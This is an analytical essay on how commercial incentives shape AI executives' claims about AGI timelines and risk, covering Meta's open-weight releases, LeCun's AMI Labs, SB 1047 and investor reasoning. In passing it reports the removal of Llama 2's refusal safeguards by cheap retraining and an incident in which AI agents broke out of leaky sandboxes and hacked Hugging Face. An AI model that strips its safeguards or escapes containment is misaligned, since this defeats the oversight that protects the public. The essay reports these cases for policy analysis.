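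Open release also helps with hiring. Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that researchers want to work on systems that many people will adopt. Open release hurts rivals that charge for access to their models, because they cannot charge much more than the cost of running a free model that is nearly as good. Zuckerberg wrote that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, since Meta did not sell access. Llama's license also required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, a condition that affected hardly anyone except Meta's biggest competitors.

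Part of this reasoning depends on how fast AI improves. Zuckerberg expected the field to stay so competitive that giving away any single model would not give away a large lead. That is plausible if models improve steadily and companies copy one another, but much less plausible if one company is about to build a system that can do most of the world's paid work, because that company would be giving away something worth trillions of dollars. If AGI is distant, open release therefore looks cheaper as well as safer.

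### Why a distant AGI makes release easier to defend

A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter, ban a user or switch the model off, but it can't do any of this to copies on other people's machines. In February 2023, for example, Meta offered its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. In July 2025, Sam Altman explained his decision to delay an OpenAI release by saying that once weights are out, nobody can pull them back.

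Users can also remove the developer's safeguards. In *BadLlama*, Pranav Gade and colleagues (2023) retrained a Llama 2 model for less than $200 so that it no longer refused harmful requests. A company that publishes weights therefore has to consider what the most hostile user could turn the model into, including with tools developed later.

Outside developers will build on Llama only if they expect another Llama next year, so Meta had to defend a policy of publishing weights and argue that the next few models would be harmless as well as the current one. That argument is easier to make if AGI is decades away, because the next few models will probably be somewhat better chatbots and the policy looks safe for years. If AGI is three years away, the company has to say at which model it will stop publishing weights.

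Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, used this argument in July 2023, the day after Meta released Llama 2. He told the BBC that warnings about human extinction concerned models that did not exist yet. He said the models Meta was releasing were far short of those and in many ways "quite stupid".

Releasing a model's weights can be dangerous even if AGI is distant. A model far below human level in most respects might still help someone attack a hospital's computers or make a pathogen. But releasing a dangerous model is not always wrong. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with search engines and other models. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, publishing another adds little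 risk.

An interest in releasing weights also need not lead to skepticism about near-term AGI, because someone can expect AGI soon and favor openness for that very reason. If AGI will be the most powerful tool ever built, the worst outcome may be that one company or government has it alone, and giving it to everyone may be the best protection. In January 2024 Zuckerberg said that Meta was trying to build general intelligence and intended to open-source it responsibly. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had drawn the opposite conclusion in March 2023, telling The Verge that open-sourcing AGI made no sense if it was going to be extremely potent. Each man's conclusion suited his company, since Meta gave its models away and OpenAI sold access.

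A company that publishes model weights needs people to believe either that the danger is small or that openness reduces it. The claim that AGI is far off supports only the first belief, and other arguments could support that belief too.

### LeCun, Meta and SB 1047

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and disagrees with both of them about the dangers of AI. He doubts, on technical grounds, that language models can reach human-level intelligence, and he left Meta after twelve years to found a start-up that takes a different approach.

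In October 2023 Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that it was premature to worry about existential risk until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. He said that regulating AI research would be counterproductive, and that the companies asking for it wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety", meaning rules that protect established firms from competition. Later that month he wrote on X that if the warnings from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei succeeded, a few companies would control AI.

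LeCun argued that dangerous AI is too far away to regulate, which would be wrong if he had misjudged the technology. He also argued that regulation would concentrate power, which could be true even if AGI were due next year.

A California bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, tested both arguments in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold no public model had clearly passed. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire auditors and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply.

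The bill was harder on open developers than on closed ones. An early version required developers to be able to shut their models down, which they can't do once other people have their own copies. Wiener narrowed this to copies under the developer's control. He also shifted responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million on retraining a model. But Meta could still have been held responsible for modifications that cost less, and *BadLlama* had shown that a harmful one could be made cheaply. Meta said the bill would discourage open release. LeCun said it rested on an illusion of existential risk that a few think tanks had promoted.

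Meta was very worried about liability for catastrophes, which is a little odd if it was confident that the danger was tiny. A company that put the chance of a $1 billion disaster at one in 100,000 a year would expect to pay $10,000 a year on average. But a company that thinks a disaster is very unlikely may still fear lawsuits. No court had decided what "reasonable care" meant for a model that strangers could retrain, and a company can spend years and a lot of money on a lawsuit even when it wins.

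LeCun's charge of regulatory capture fits poorly with how the closed companies responded to SB 1047 in California. If they wanted safety rules to shut out open competitors, they should have welcomed the bill. Of the three companies whose leaders LeCun had named, OpenAI and Google opposed it, and only Anthropic gave it even cautious support. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The other two may still have wanted a different kind of protection. Altman had proposed a federal licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, and OpenAI said that rules of this kind should come from Washington.

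Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be equally dangerous. His reasons did not depend on AGI being distant.

Llama probably did not make LeCun a skeptic. In September 2019, more than three years before Meta released Llama, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in Scientific American. They argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that machines would lack this desire because animals acquired it through evolution. Selection explains his role better than motivated belief does, because Meta already employed a famous scientist whose sincere opinions suited its release policy, which gave the company good reason to let him talk. In November 2025, when Meta had become more guarded about openness and LeCun was about to leave,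 he was still accusing Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence.

### Meta becomes careful, then changes its mind again

Zuckerberg announced the change in policy in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short statement dated July 30, 2025. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves and that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, was "now in sight". He said it would raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

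A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company's position had not changed and that it would keep training both open and closed models (Bellan, 2025, *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*). There was some basis for this, since Zuckerberg had already said in 2024 that releasing models might become irresponsible if their capabilities changed enough (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*).

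In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, but kept the weights private. Other companies could get access only through a private preview for selected partners, an arrangement Fortune (2026) called more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Zuckerberg promised on Threads, Meta's social network, that the Muse family would include open models later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

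Meta soon reversed itself again. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights in August 2026 and promised five days later to publish them. On the day of the promise, Meta also released Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model that can run on a laptop, under a permissive license. In October it introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026) describes as its most capable models, and offered them through a paid service. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open, which it described in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026). That title would be false if Meta had also published the weights of Muse Wonder, so it had evidently kept its best models closed and given away the previous one.

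In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg defends the reopening while expecting people to be using superintelligence "in the next few years". He argues that openness would keep power from being concentrated, not that powerful AI is further off than he had thought. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He makes the same argument about hacking, where a single attacker with superintelligence could break into almost anything, while wide access would let defenders repair every system. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

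From the letter of 2024 to the essay of 2026, Zuckerberg increasingly spoke of superintelligence as close, while Meta went from open to closed to partly open, so his timeline does not explain Meta's release policy. His statements about danger follow the policy more closely. In 2024, when Meta published its best models, he wrote that open models should be safer because more people could examine them, and he referred to "truly catastrophic science fiction scenarios". In 2025, as Meta prepared to close its models, he stressed new safety concerns. When it began to reopen them, he said the main danger came from the companies that keep their models closed. The dates alone are not enough to tell whether the policy influenced what he said about danger or his beliefs about danger influenced the policy.

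*Superintelligence is a dragon*, in the newsletter Platformer, is less charitable. It calls the essay self-serving and links its policy proposals to Meta's business interests. Its author discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic. Looser limits on training data, for example, would help Meta in lawsuits brought by artists and writers. Legal protection for *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's output, would let Meta's models learn from those of the leading laboratories.

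Platformer also points out that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle irreversible harm. On biological weapons, he writes that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". This could work for a model on Meta's own servers, but it would come too late for published weights, because the people causing the harm would already have copies. Zuckerberg does suggest controlling the physical materials and speeding up cures, which would help even then, but his argument still assumes that the first disaster will be small enough to learn from.

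### Competition, cost and capability

Llama's decline is enough to explain why Meta reconsidered openness. In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg predicted that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from the following year. But Llama 4 was poorly received when it came out in April 2025, and Patience notes that Chinese companies then took a large share of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A company that publishes its methods while it is behind helps its competitors stay ahead. The Next Web (2026) described Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed as an attempt to protect technical advances while the company caught up.

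But the same weakness can also explain why Meta reopened, so it is not a very good predictor of either choice. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta returned to openness partly to regain momentum after falling short of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it wanted to reassure investors and win political support.

Meta may have different commercial interests in its best model and its second best. Zuckerberg writes in an essay that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 about ten weeks after launching the model, when it had a better one to sell. It may be charging for its best model while the lead lasts, then using the older one to draw developers away from Chinese alternatives. The extra safety training Meta gave the open version could also explain the delay.

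Meta's costs were also rising. Its capital spending grew from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, much of it for AI. In 2024 Zuckerberg could say that Meta did not sell access to models. By 2026 it did, so one of the letter's main business reasons for openness no longer applied to Meta's best models. The essay describes an auction in which people will bid for more computing power.

Capability gains could also have made Meta more careful, as Zuckerberg had said they might. On the day it launched Muse Spark, the company published a stricter version of its rules for assessing dangerous models, described in Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). But if Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights in April because of the danger, it has to explain why a later version's weights were safe to publish in October. Meta says that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds for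 release and that its safeguards tested well. However, PyTorch's announcement, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), promotes tools for retraining the model, and Gade's team removed Llama 2's safeguards by retraining it. The release is reassuring only if the model lacks the dangerous abilities, or if Meta tested what it could do after hostile retraining.

Zuckerberg has at least given up some control over these decisions. According to the essay, Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. The company could lose money if the directors say no.

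Commercial motives best explain the sequence. Meta closed its models when it was behind its competitors and had a product to sell, and reopened the older ones when Chinese developers were winning the users it wanted. Real concern about capability may well have contributed, but it does not by itself explain why the policy changed twice in six months.

### Developers who expect AGI and publish anyway

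DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, is a clear counterexample to the idea that giving models away makes developers believe AGI is distant. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese technology publication 36Kr in July 2024 that DeepSeek's goal was AGI, which might be two, five or ten years away. In the same interview he defended publishing the company's models, saying that keeping them closed would give only a temporary advantage and that engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work. Six months later DeepSeek published R1, a model close to OpenAI's best public system at the time, under a license that lets anyone use it for almost anything.

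Liang gives reasons similar to Zuckerberg's about competition and recruitment, without suggesting that AGI is far off. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference in November 2025 that AI could take over most remaining human work within ten to twenty years, and that technology companies should warn the public. Chen was talking about jobs, which closed models threaten just as much, so the warning is weak evidence of how DeepSeek sees the particular risks of open weights. DeepSeek may also have had less need to argue that its models were harmless, because a reassuring forecast helps an open developer most when someone has the power to stop the release, and DeepSeek was not facing a bill like SB 1047.

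OpenAI is a harder case for the theory because it had long profited from keeping its models closed. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. The same month he said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. That August it published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

OpenAI defended the release with a test of the larger model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as a hostile user might. It still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In biology it was at most slightly ahead of existing open models. This marginal-risk argument does not depend on how soon AGI arrives.

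OpenAI also gave up little with the release. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model that it kept closed. Meta later did much the same, introducing Muse Wonder three days before it gave away Muse Spark 1.2. A developer that publishes only its second-best models can defend each one with tests, without making any forecast. A forecast that AGI is far off is more useful to a company that has promised to keep publishing its best work. In his 2026 essay, Zuckerberg promises only "some open source models", which Patience says leaves Meta room to withhold others.

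## Raising money for an alternative to large language models

Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which had no model to sell or give away. A start-up in that position offers investors a forecast. LeCun's is that LLMs will never reach human-level intelligence but a different kind of system can. In March 2026, investors put just over $1 billion into the company.

### What the pitch has to establish

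A founder with an alternative to LLMs has to persuade investors that LLMs will stall short of AGI, that the alternative will not, and that the founder's team will get it working first. An investor could agree that LLMs will stall but conclude that AI is a bad investment, or could believe in the alternative but expect Google, which has far more computers, to copy it as soon as it looks promising.

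Some founders are working on alternatives whose value doesn't depend on LLMs stalling. Flapping Airplanes, a lab founded in late 2025, wants to train AI with less data and computing power. That would be valuable even if LLMs reached AGI, because everyone would want to build it more cheaply. The company raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its value in January, as Stanciuc reported in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (2026).

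Founders making this pitch also don't need to claim that AGI is far off. Few funds would wait that long, so founders can raise money more easily by being pessimistic about the leading method and optimistic about their own. When LeCun launched AMI Labs, he told the news agency AFP that its goal was to produce "fairly universal intelligent systems" within three to five years. On its own, that goal could sound like those of the executives he criticizes.

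### AMI Labs

LeCun directed FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, for five years before he became chief AI scientist (Smith, 2025, *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*). By 2025 FAIR was losing influence. Former employees described it as "dying a slow death" while Meta favored its commercial teams (Fortune, 2025), and in October Meta cut about 600 AI jobs.

LeCun's research was on *world models*, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings change, including in response to actions. Meta was concentrating on catching up with other companies' LLMs, a goal that did not interest him. In November he told Mark Zuckerberg that he could do the work "faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta", as he later recounted to WIRED (quoted in eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup*, 2026). Meta did not invest in AMI, but Zuckerberg was open to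 working together, and LeCun has suggested that AMI's systems could one day run on Meta's smart glasses.

Fundraising talks began within weeks. LeCun sought about €500 million, according to a leaked pitch deck, and raised €890 million ($1.03 billion), which The Next Web believed was the largest seed round ever raised by a European start-up (*Yann LeCun just raised $1bn*, 2026). LeCun told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that the people involved called it a "coconut" round because it was too big for a seed (Knees and Holtermann, *The entire industry is digging the same trench*, 2026). Investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before the new money (Bloomberg Law, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026), or about $4.5 billion with it.

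Five investors led the round: Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Bezos Expeditions, which invests the personal fortune of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, also took part, as did Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. LeCun became executive chairman. The chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who founded the medical AI company Nabla and remains its chairman. Nabla will get first access to AMI's technology.

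The investors were funding a research program and the people to run it, most of whom came from Meta. AMI had no product or revenue, and LeCun said it would spend its first year entirely on research. In June it still had about a dozen staff, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Its Paris base also appealed to people who wanted a leading laboratory that was neither American nor Chinese.

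### LeCun's case against LLMs

LeCun's best-known argument compares the amount of text used to train an LLM with the amount of visual data a child receives. 凤凰网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) describes an interview in which he repeated the calculation. A large model is trained on 20 to 30 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). At about three bytes each, 30 trillion tokens take up 90 terabytes, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerve has carried about two megabytes a second to the brain, or 115 terabytes in total. LeCun rounds both figures to 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

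The comparison counts bytes, which are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, while text is a condensed record of what people found worth writing down. People born blind grow up as intelligent as anyone else without any of those 115 terabytes. The leading models now learn from images and sound as well as text, and by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. So LeCun could be right about text and still be wrong about the systems companies were selling in 2026.

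He has a stronger case on perception. *Humanity's First Exam* showed that current models still fail at visual questions that people find easy, which would be expected if LLMs know too little about the physical world. People can also share part of this view without having a stake in AMI. Tom Zahavy works at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells LLMs, and has argued in a paper that these models lack the creative leaps of human genius and need to build physical intuition in simulated environments.

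LeCun also argues that LLMs cannot plan. In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown University that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their own actions, and that choosing actions without such predictions is bad and possibly dangerous (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). This argument now looks weaker, at least for work done in symbols, because agents that finish day-long programming tasks or write long computer-checked proofs must have some way of choosing useful steps. LeCun can reply that he has always accepted that LLMs are good with symbols, and that clearing up a stranger's kitchen would be a better test.

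A third argument, which he used in talks in 2023, is mathematical. An LLM writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of causing an unrecoverable error. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on track is then (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer stays on track 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 tries. The formula is correct if errors are independent and permanent, but models often correct their earlier mistakes. AI could not have produced the long proofs of 2026 if errors had accumulated at close to that rate.

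His alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which he proposed in 2022. To produce the next few seconds of a video of a car approaching a junction on a windy day, a generative model must predict how every leaf will move, which is impossible. A JEPA instead converts the video so far into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, does the same for the next few seconds, and learns to predict the second list from the first. Because it doesn't have to reproduce the picture, its embeddings can omit the leaves and keep the car's position and speed.

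The system could make perfect predictions by giving every video the same embedding, but those predictions would be useless. Researchers call this collapse, and they prevent it by adding a second term to the training objective that penalizes embeddings for being too alike. To plan, the system also needs to take a proposed action as an input. It can then predict the results of braking and turning, and choose the action whose result is closer to the goal.

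The design is reasonable, but nobody has shown that it leads to human-level intelligence. In May 2026, researchers close to LeCun posted a formal proof about what a JEPA learns and a new benchmark. Current world models were brittle on the benchmark, according to Tech Times.

### The investor's arithmetic

Brown University's account of the lecture said investors "seem to be coming around to LeCun's point of view", citing the billion dollars AMI had raised. But investors can back a company they expect to fail.

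Suppose AMI would be worth $450 billion if it succeeded, about a quarter of Anthropic's value on its first day of trading, and nothing if it failed. An investor who buys in when the company is worth $4.5 billion breaks even if the probability of success, *p*, satisfies

*p* × $450 billion = $4.5 billion,

which makes *p* 1%.

The actual threshold is higher because the first investors' stake will shrink as AMI sells the shares it will have to sell to pay for its research, and because they could have earned money elsewhere while they waited. If later rounds shrink their stake to 40% of its original size, and they want a return of 15% a year for ten years, each dollar of AMI's eventual value is worth about ten cents to them today. That raises the chance of success they need to 10%.

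Even an investor who uses the higher threshold can back AMI while believing that LLMs will probably reach AGI. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that LLMs will stall, a 50% chance that world models would then succeed, and a 50% chance that AMI would be the company to do it. Multiplied together, these give AMI a 10% chance of success, which is enough for her to invest. She could accept even lower odds if AMI might be worth something without reaching its goal. For example, its models might run factory robots, or a larger company might buy it for its researchers.

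Several of AMI's backers have committed much more money to LLMs, so they can fund LeCun without having to decide whether he is right. Nvidia's $30 billion commitment to OpenAI is 29 times the size of AMI's round, and Amazon, where Bezos made his fortune, has promised OpenAI up to $50 billion. Bezos also reportedly backed a $500 million round for another AI start-up (Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*).

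AMI's valuation also reflects the opinions of the investors who backed it and leaves out those who declined. Someone who thinks a public company is worthless can short its shares and push the price down, but there is no practical way to do this with a private company like AMI.

The total invested in each method is a better guide, though still a rough one. World Labs, another company working on AI beyond language, raised $1 billion, and Odyssey, a world-model start-up, raised $310 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion, as Dotson reported in *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation* (2026). With AMI and Flapping Airplanes, the total is about $3.3 billion, less than 3% of the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in a single round. This ratio exaggerates the difference in confidence, because LLM companies need more money to buy far more computers. But it gives no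 sign that investors as a group have given up on LLMs.

### Did the view follow the money?

LeCun was skeptical of LLMs several years before he founded his company. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model could learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. His position paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", published that June, five months before ChatGPT appeared, introduced JEPA and argued that making existing models bigger would not be enough.

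He said the same in 2025 while still at Meta: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." After he left, his language became ruder, though the substance hardly changed over the four years. He called the idea that LLMs would reach human-level intelligence "simply false" in January 2026, "complete nonsense" in March and "complete BS" at Brown in April. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July he was more polite, calling LLMs useful but no route to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

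AMI's 2026 funding round cannot explain LeCun's 2022 paper. He did have a stake before AMI existed, because his research at Meta competed with LLMs for staff and computers, and he would have gained if his bosses had agreed with him. But by 2025 Meta was spending billions on LLMs and trying to hire people who believed in them, so his public doubts did not help his employer. The explanation that best fits the history is that investors who wanted to bet on a different method looked for a famous scientist who had been recommending one for years.

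Money could still affect what LeCun believes from now on. Deciding in 2024 that LLMs were enough would have caused him some embarrassment, but deciding it now would mean telling his investors that they funded the wrong thing. He was slow to change his mind even before he had investors, and scientists often cling to a theory without any financial reason to. By 2023 chatbots were easily answering questions about objects on tables, so his prediction to Fridman had failed, but he went on saying that text could not teach a model about the physical world.

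He did change his estimate of how soon his own method might work. Before he raised the money, he said world models might take about a decade to mature, according to Fortune. On launch day in March, he was aiming for "fairly universal intelligent systems" in three to five years. Three weeks later at Brown, he said that "at the very best" people might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it.

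These statements can all be true, because a system could be useful in almost every industry and still fall well short of a person. The founder may also have adjusted the message slightly for each audience, since the most hopeful version went to the business press on the day of the announcement and a more cautious one went to a university audience. Three remarks are too few to tell. If so, the adjustment made AGI sound closer. Founders have an incentive to give short timelines for their own methods, as do the heads of LLM companies.

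LeCun's remarks about danger fit AMI's interests less well. In October 2026 he told Forlini (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026) that he was not worried by recent incidents in which AI agents had gone out of control. In one of them, in July, OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. He said the agents had done what people asked, and he blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the sealed environments that should have contained them. He called Anthropic's Dario Amodei "completely deluded" and described warnings that AI could kill everyone as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

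*‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) describes AMI as a company that builds "world models for industry". LeCun had told the Brown audience that agents which cannot foresee the results of their actions might be dangerous, and AMI hopes to sell agents that can. The company might therefore have preferred him to say in the October interview that the incidents proved his point, but he did not. AMI would gain if governments left AI research alone, so the interview was not a statement against interest, but it sounds much more like the opinions he has held since at least 2019 than like a sales pitch.

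LeCun also questioned the motives of people in AI safety, saying they "usually have an agenda to push". He meant effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes AI risk seriously, and he noted that Amodei's sister is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded a large charity close to the movement. By the same standard, anyone could dismiss LeCun's views by pointing to the $1.03 billion he raised. Neither the marriage nor the money helps establish whether better sandboxes would have stopped the agents.

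LeCun's financial interests are also more mixed than his speeches suggest. In August 2026 he joined 224 Ventures, a fund with more than $100 million that invests in young AI companies (Stanciuc, *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M*, 2026). One of his partners there is Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models. Many young AI companies build their products on LLMs, so LeCun may well make some money if LLMs keep improving.

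### A small model against a large one

On October 29, 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero of Brown University published research that seemed to support AMI's case. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) reports that a small JEPA beat LLMs with up to 660 times as many parameters. An AI influencer wrote on X that "LeCun was right", according to *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026). Balestriero and LeCun both list AMI Labs among their affiliations, which is a good reason to look closely at what they measured.

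The hypothesis in the title comes from Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who proposed in 2024 that models trained on different kinds of data come to organize the world in similar ways as they grow. To test this, researchers take 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they find the ten others that an image model treats as most similar, and the ten captions that a text model treats as most similar to that picture's caption. The score is the fraction of the ten that match, which would be about 0.01 for two unrelated models.

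Balestriero and LeCun trained a text model with 109 million parameters on descriptions of 940 million web images, with three texts per image. They trained it to give texts about the same image, which they call "good views", similar embeddings. The model agreed with the image model DINOv2 on about 1.8 out of ten neighbors (a score of 0.184), while Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese LLM with 72 billion parameters, agreed on about 1.5 (0.154).

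The comparison with models of the same size is more informative. An identical network trained on the same texts to predict the next token, as LLMs do, scored 0.111. It needed 900 million training samples to reach that score, while a good-view JEPA reached 0.109 with 21.6 million, or 42 times fewer. But a JEPA that learned from two damaged copies of a single text, without information about which texts described the same image, scored only 0.088, which is worse than next-token prediction. Most of the advantage therefore came from the information about which descriptions belong together. JEPA did benefit more from this information. In a smaller experiment with human captions, adding it raised the JEPA's score from 0.047 to 0.062, but the next-token model's only from 0.042 to 0.043.

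On the web data, that knowledge came partly from other AI systems. A captioning program built on Meta's Llama 3, with access to the images, wrote two of the three texts. When the researchers replaced its captions with paraphrases written without access to the images, the score in a smaller test fell from 0.107 to 0.060. They call the source of good views their main caveat. They also disclose that they tuned the settings only for their own method, and that one of four training runs scored just 0.121, although the average of the four was still higher than the score of any LLM they tested.

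The test has little to do with most of what people mean by intelligence. A text encoder that groups captions the way an image model groups pictures cannot answer a question, write a program or plan a route. The LLMs in the comparison date from 2024, and their developers were not trying to match DINOv2. The experiments also did not include the kind of JEPA that AMI needs for a world model, which predicts the result of an action, and the paper states that its analysis does not cover it.

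Two critics soon challenged the theory. Balestriero and LeCun had proved that, under idealized conditions, JEPAs trained separately on images and on text learn the same representation, apart from a rotation. The proof assumes that the training has only one best solution, again apart from a rotation. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, points out that this assumption generally fails in the most natural case, when both halves of every pair show exactly the same state of the world. A system can then match every pair perfectly by giving each state its own embedding, in any arrangement, so two perfectly trained systems could arrange the world in completely different ways. Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, studied a version of the training objective closer to the one in the experiments and constructed cases in which every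 best solution keeps irrelevant detail, such as the wording of a caption, even with good views.

The experiments don't depend on the proof, and Li accepts them as evidence that better pairs produce better alignment. Balestriero and LeCun had written that no experiment met the theorem's conditions exactly. The remaining result, about how to train small text encoders to agree with image models, is sound. It deserves very little weight in judging whether LLMs will stall, and that would be true even if its authors had no connection to AMI.

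### Other founders, other methods

Ilya Sutskever changed his mind in a direction that suited his new company. In March 2023, while still at OpenAI, he told Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token might be enough to surpass human performance. He left in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence, which had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. In November 2025 he told Patel that the age of scaling was over and the age of research had returned. He expected current methods to keep improving but not to produce a system that learns as well as a person, which he thought was 5 to 20 years away.

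Safe Superintelligence cannot outspend OpenAI or Google on computers, so it needs investors to think that ideas matter more than size. That incentive could explain the change in view between Patel's two interviews, but so could new evidence. By late 2024, many researchers thought that good text was running out and that making models bigger was yielding smaller gains. We can't separate these explanations using the interviews, because the company was founded at about the same time as the evidence appeared.

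François Chollet, by contrast, became less skeptical. In 2019, while at Google, he created ARC, a set of visual puzzles that tests whether a system can solve unfamiliar kinds of problems. LLMs did badly on it for years, and in June 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years by drawing everyone into LLMs. That December, OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length, scored 76% on the puzzles, or 88% with much more computing. Chollet called it a real breakthrough.

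A month later he and Mike Knoop launched Ndea, which combines deep learning with a search for short computer programs that fit a few examples. They did not announce how much they had raised. In August 2025 he said that his timeline for AGI had shortened from ten years to five because models had begun to adapt to new problems. A shorter timeline is convenient for a founder, but his reason for it was inconvenient because it credited a rival method with an ability he had said it lacked, while he was asking people to back a different method.

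David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London and raised roughly $1 billion in 2026. He wants to build systems that learn from their own experience by trial and error, without relying on human text. "The Era of Experience", his 2025 essay with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, argues that human data is running out as a source of progress. It gives no year for AGI. Like LeCun, Silver held his view long before he raised money on it. In 2021 he and three colleagues published the paper "Reward Is Enough", which argued that learning to maximize a reward could produce general intelligence.

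In a section of his position paper the following year, LeCun argued that reward is *not* enough. He thinks systems learn far too slowly by trial and error, and should first learn how the world works by watching it. So two of the best-funded critics of LLMs disagree about what should replace them. An investor who accepts all of LeCun's claims about LLMs still has to choose between his method and Silver's, or invest in both.

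## European firms and governments behind the frontier

Mistral, a Paris company, cannot tell investors that LLMs will stall, because it sells them. Like AMI Labs, it appeals to people who want a lab that is neither American nor Chinese. But it uses the same method as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with far less money. It raised €3 billion in September 2026 (Soufi, 2026, *Arthur Mensch, el joven racionalista que quiere dar a Europa una IA*), about one thirty-fifth of OpenAI's spring round. Its valuation that month was €21 billion (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). Anthropic was worth about seventy times as much after its first day of trading.

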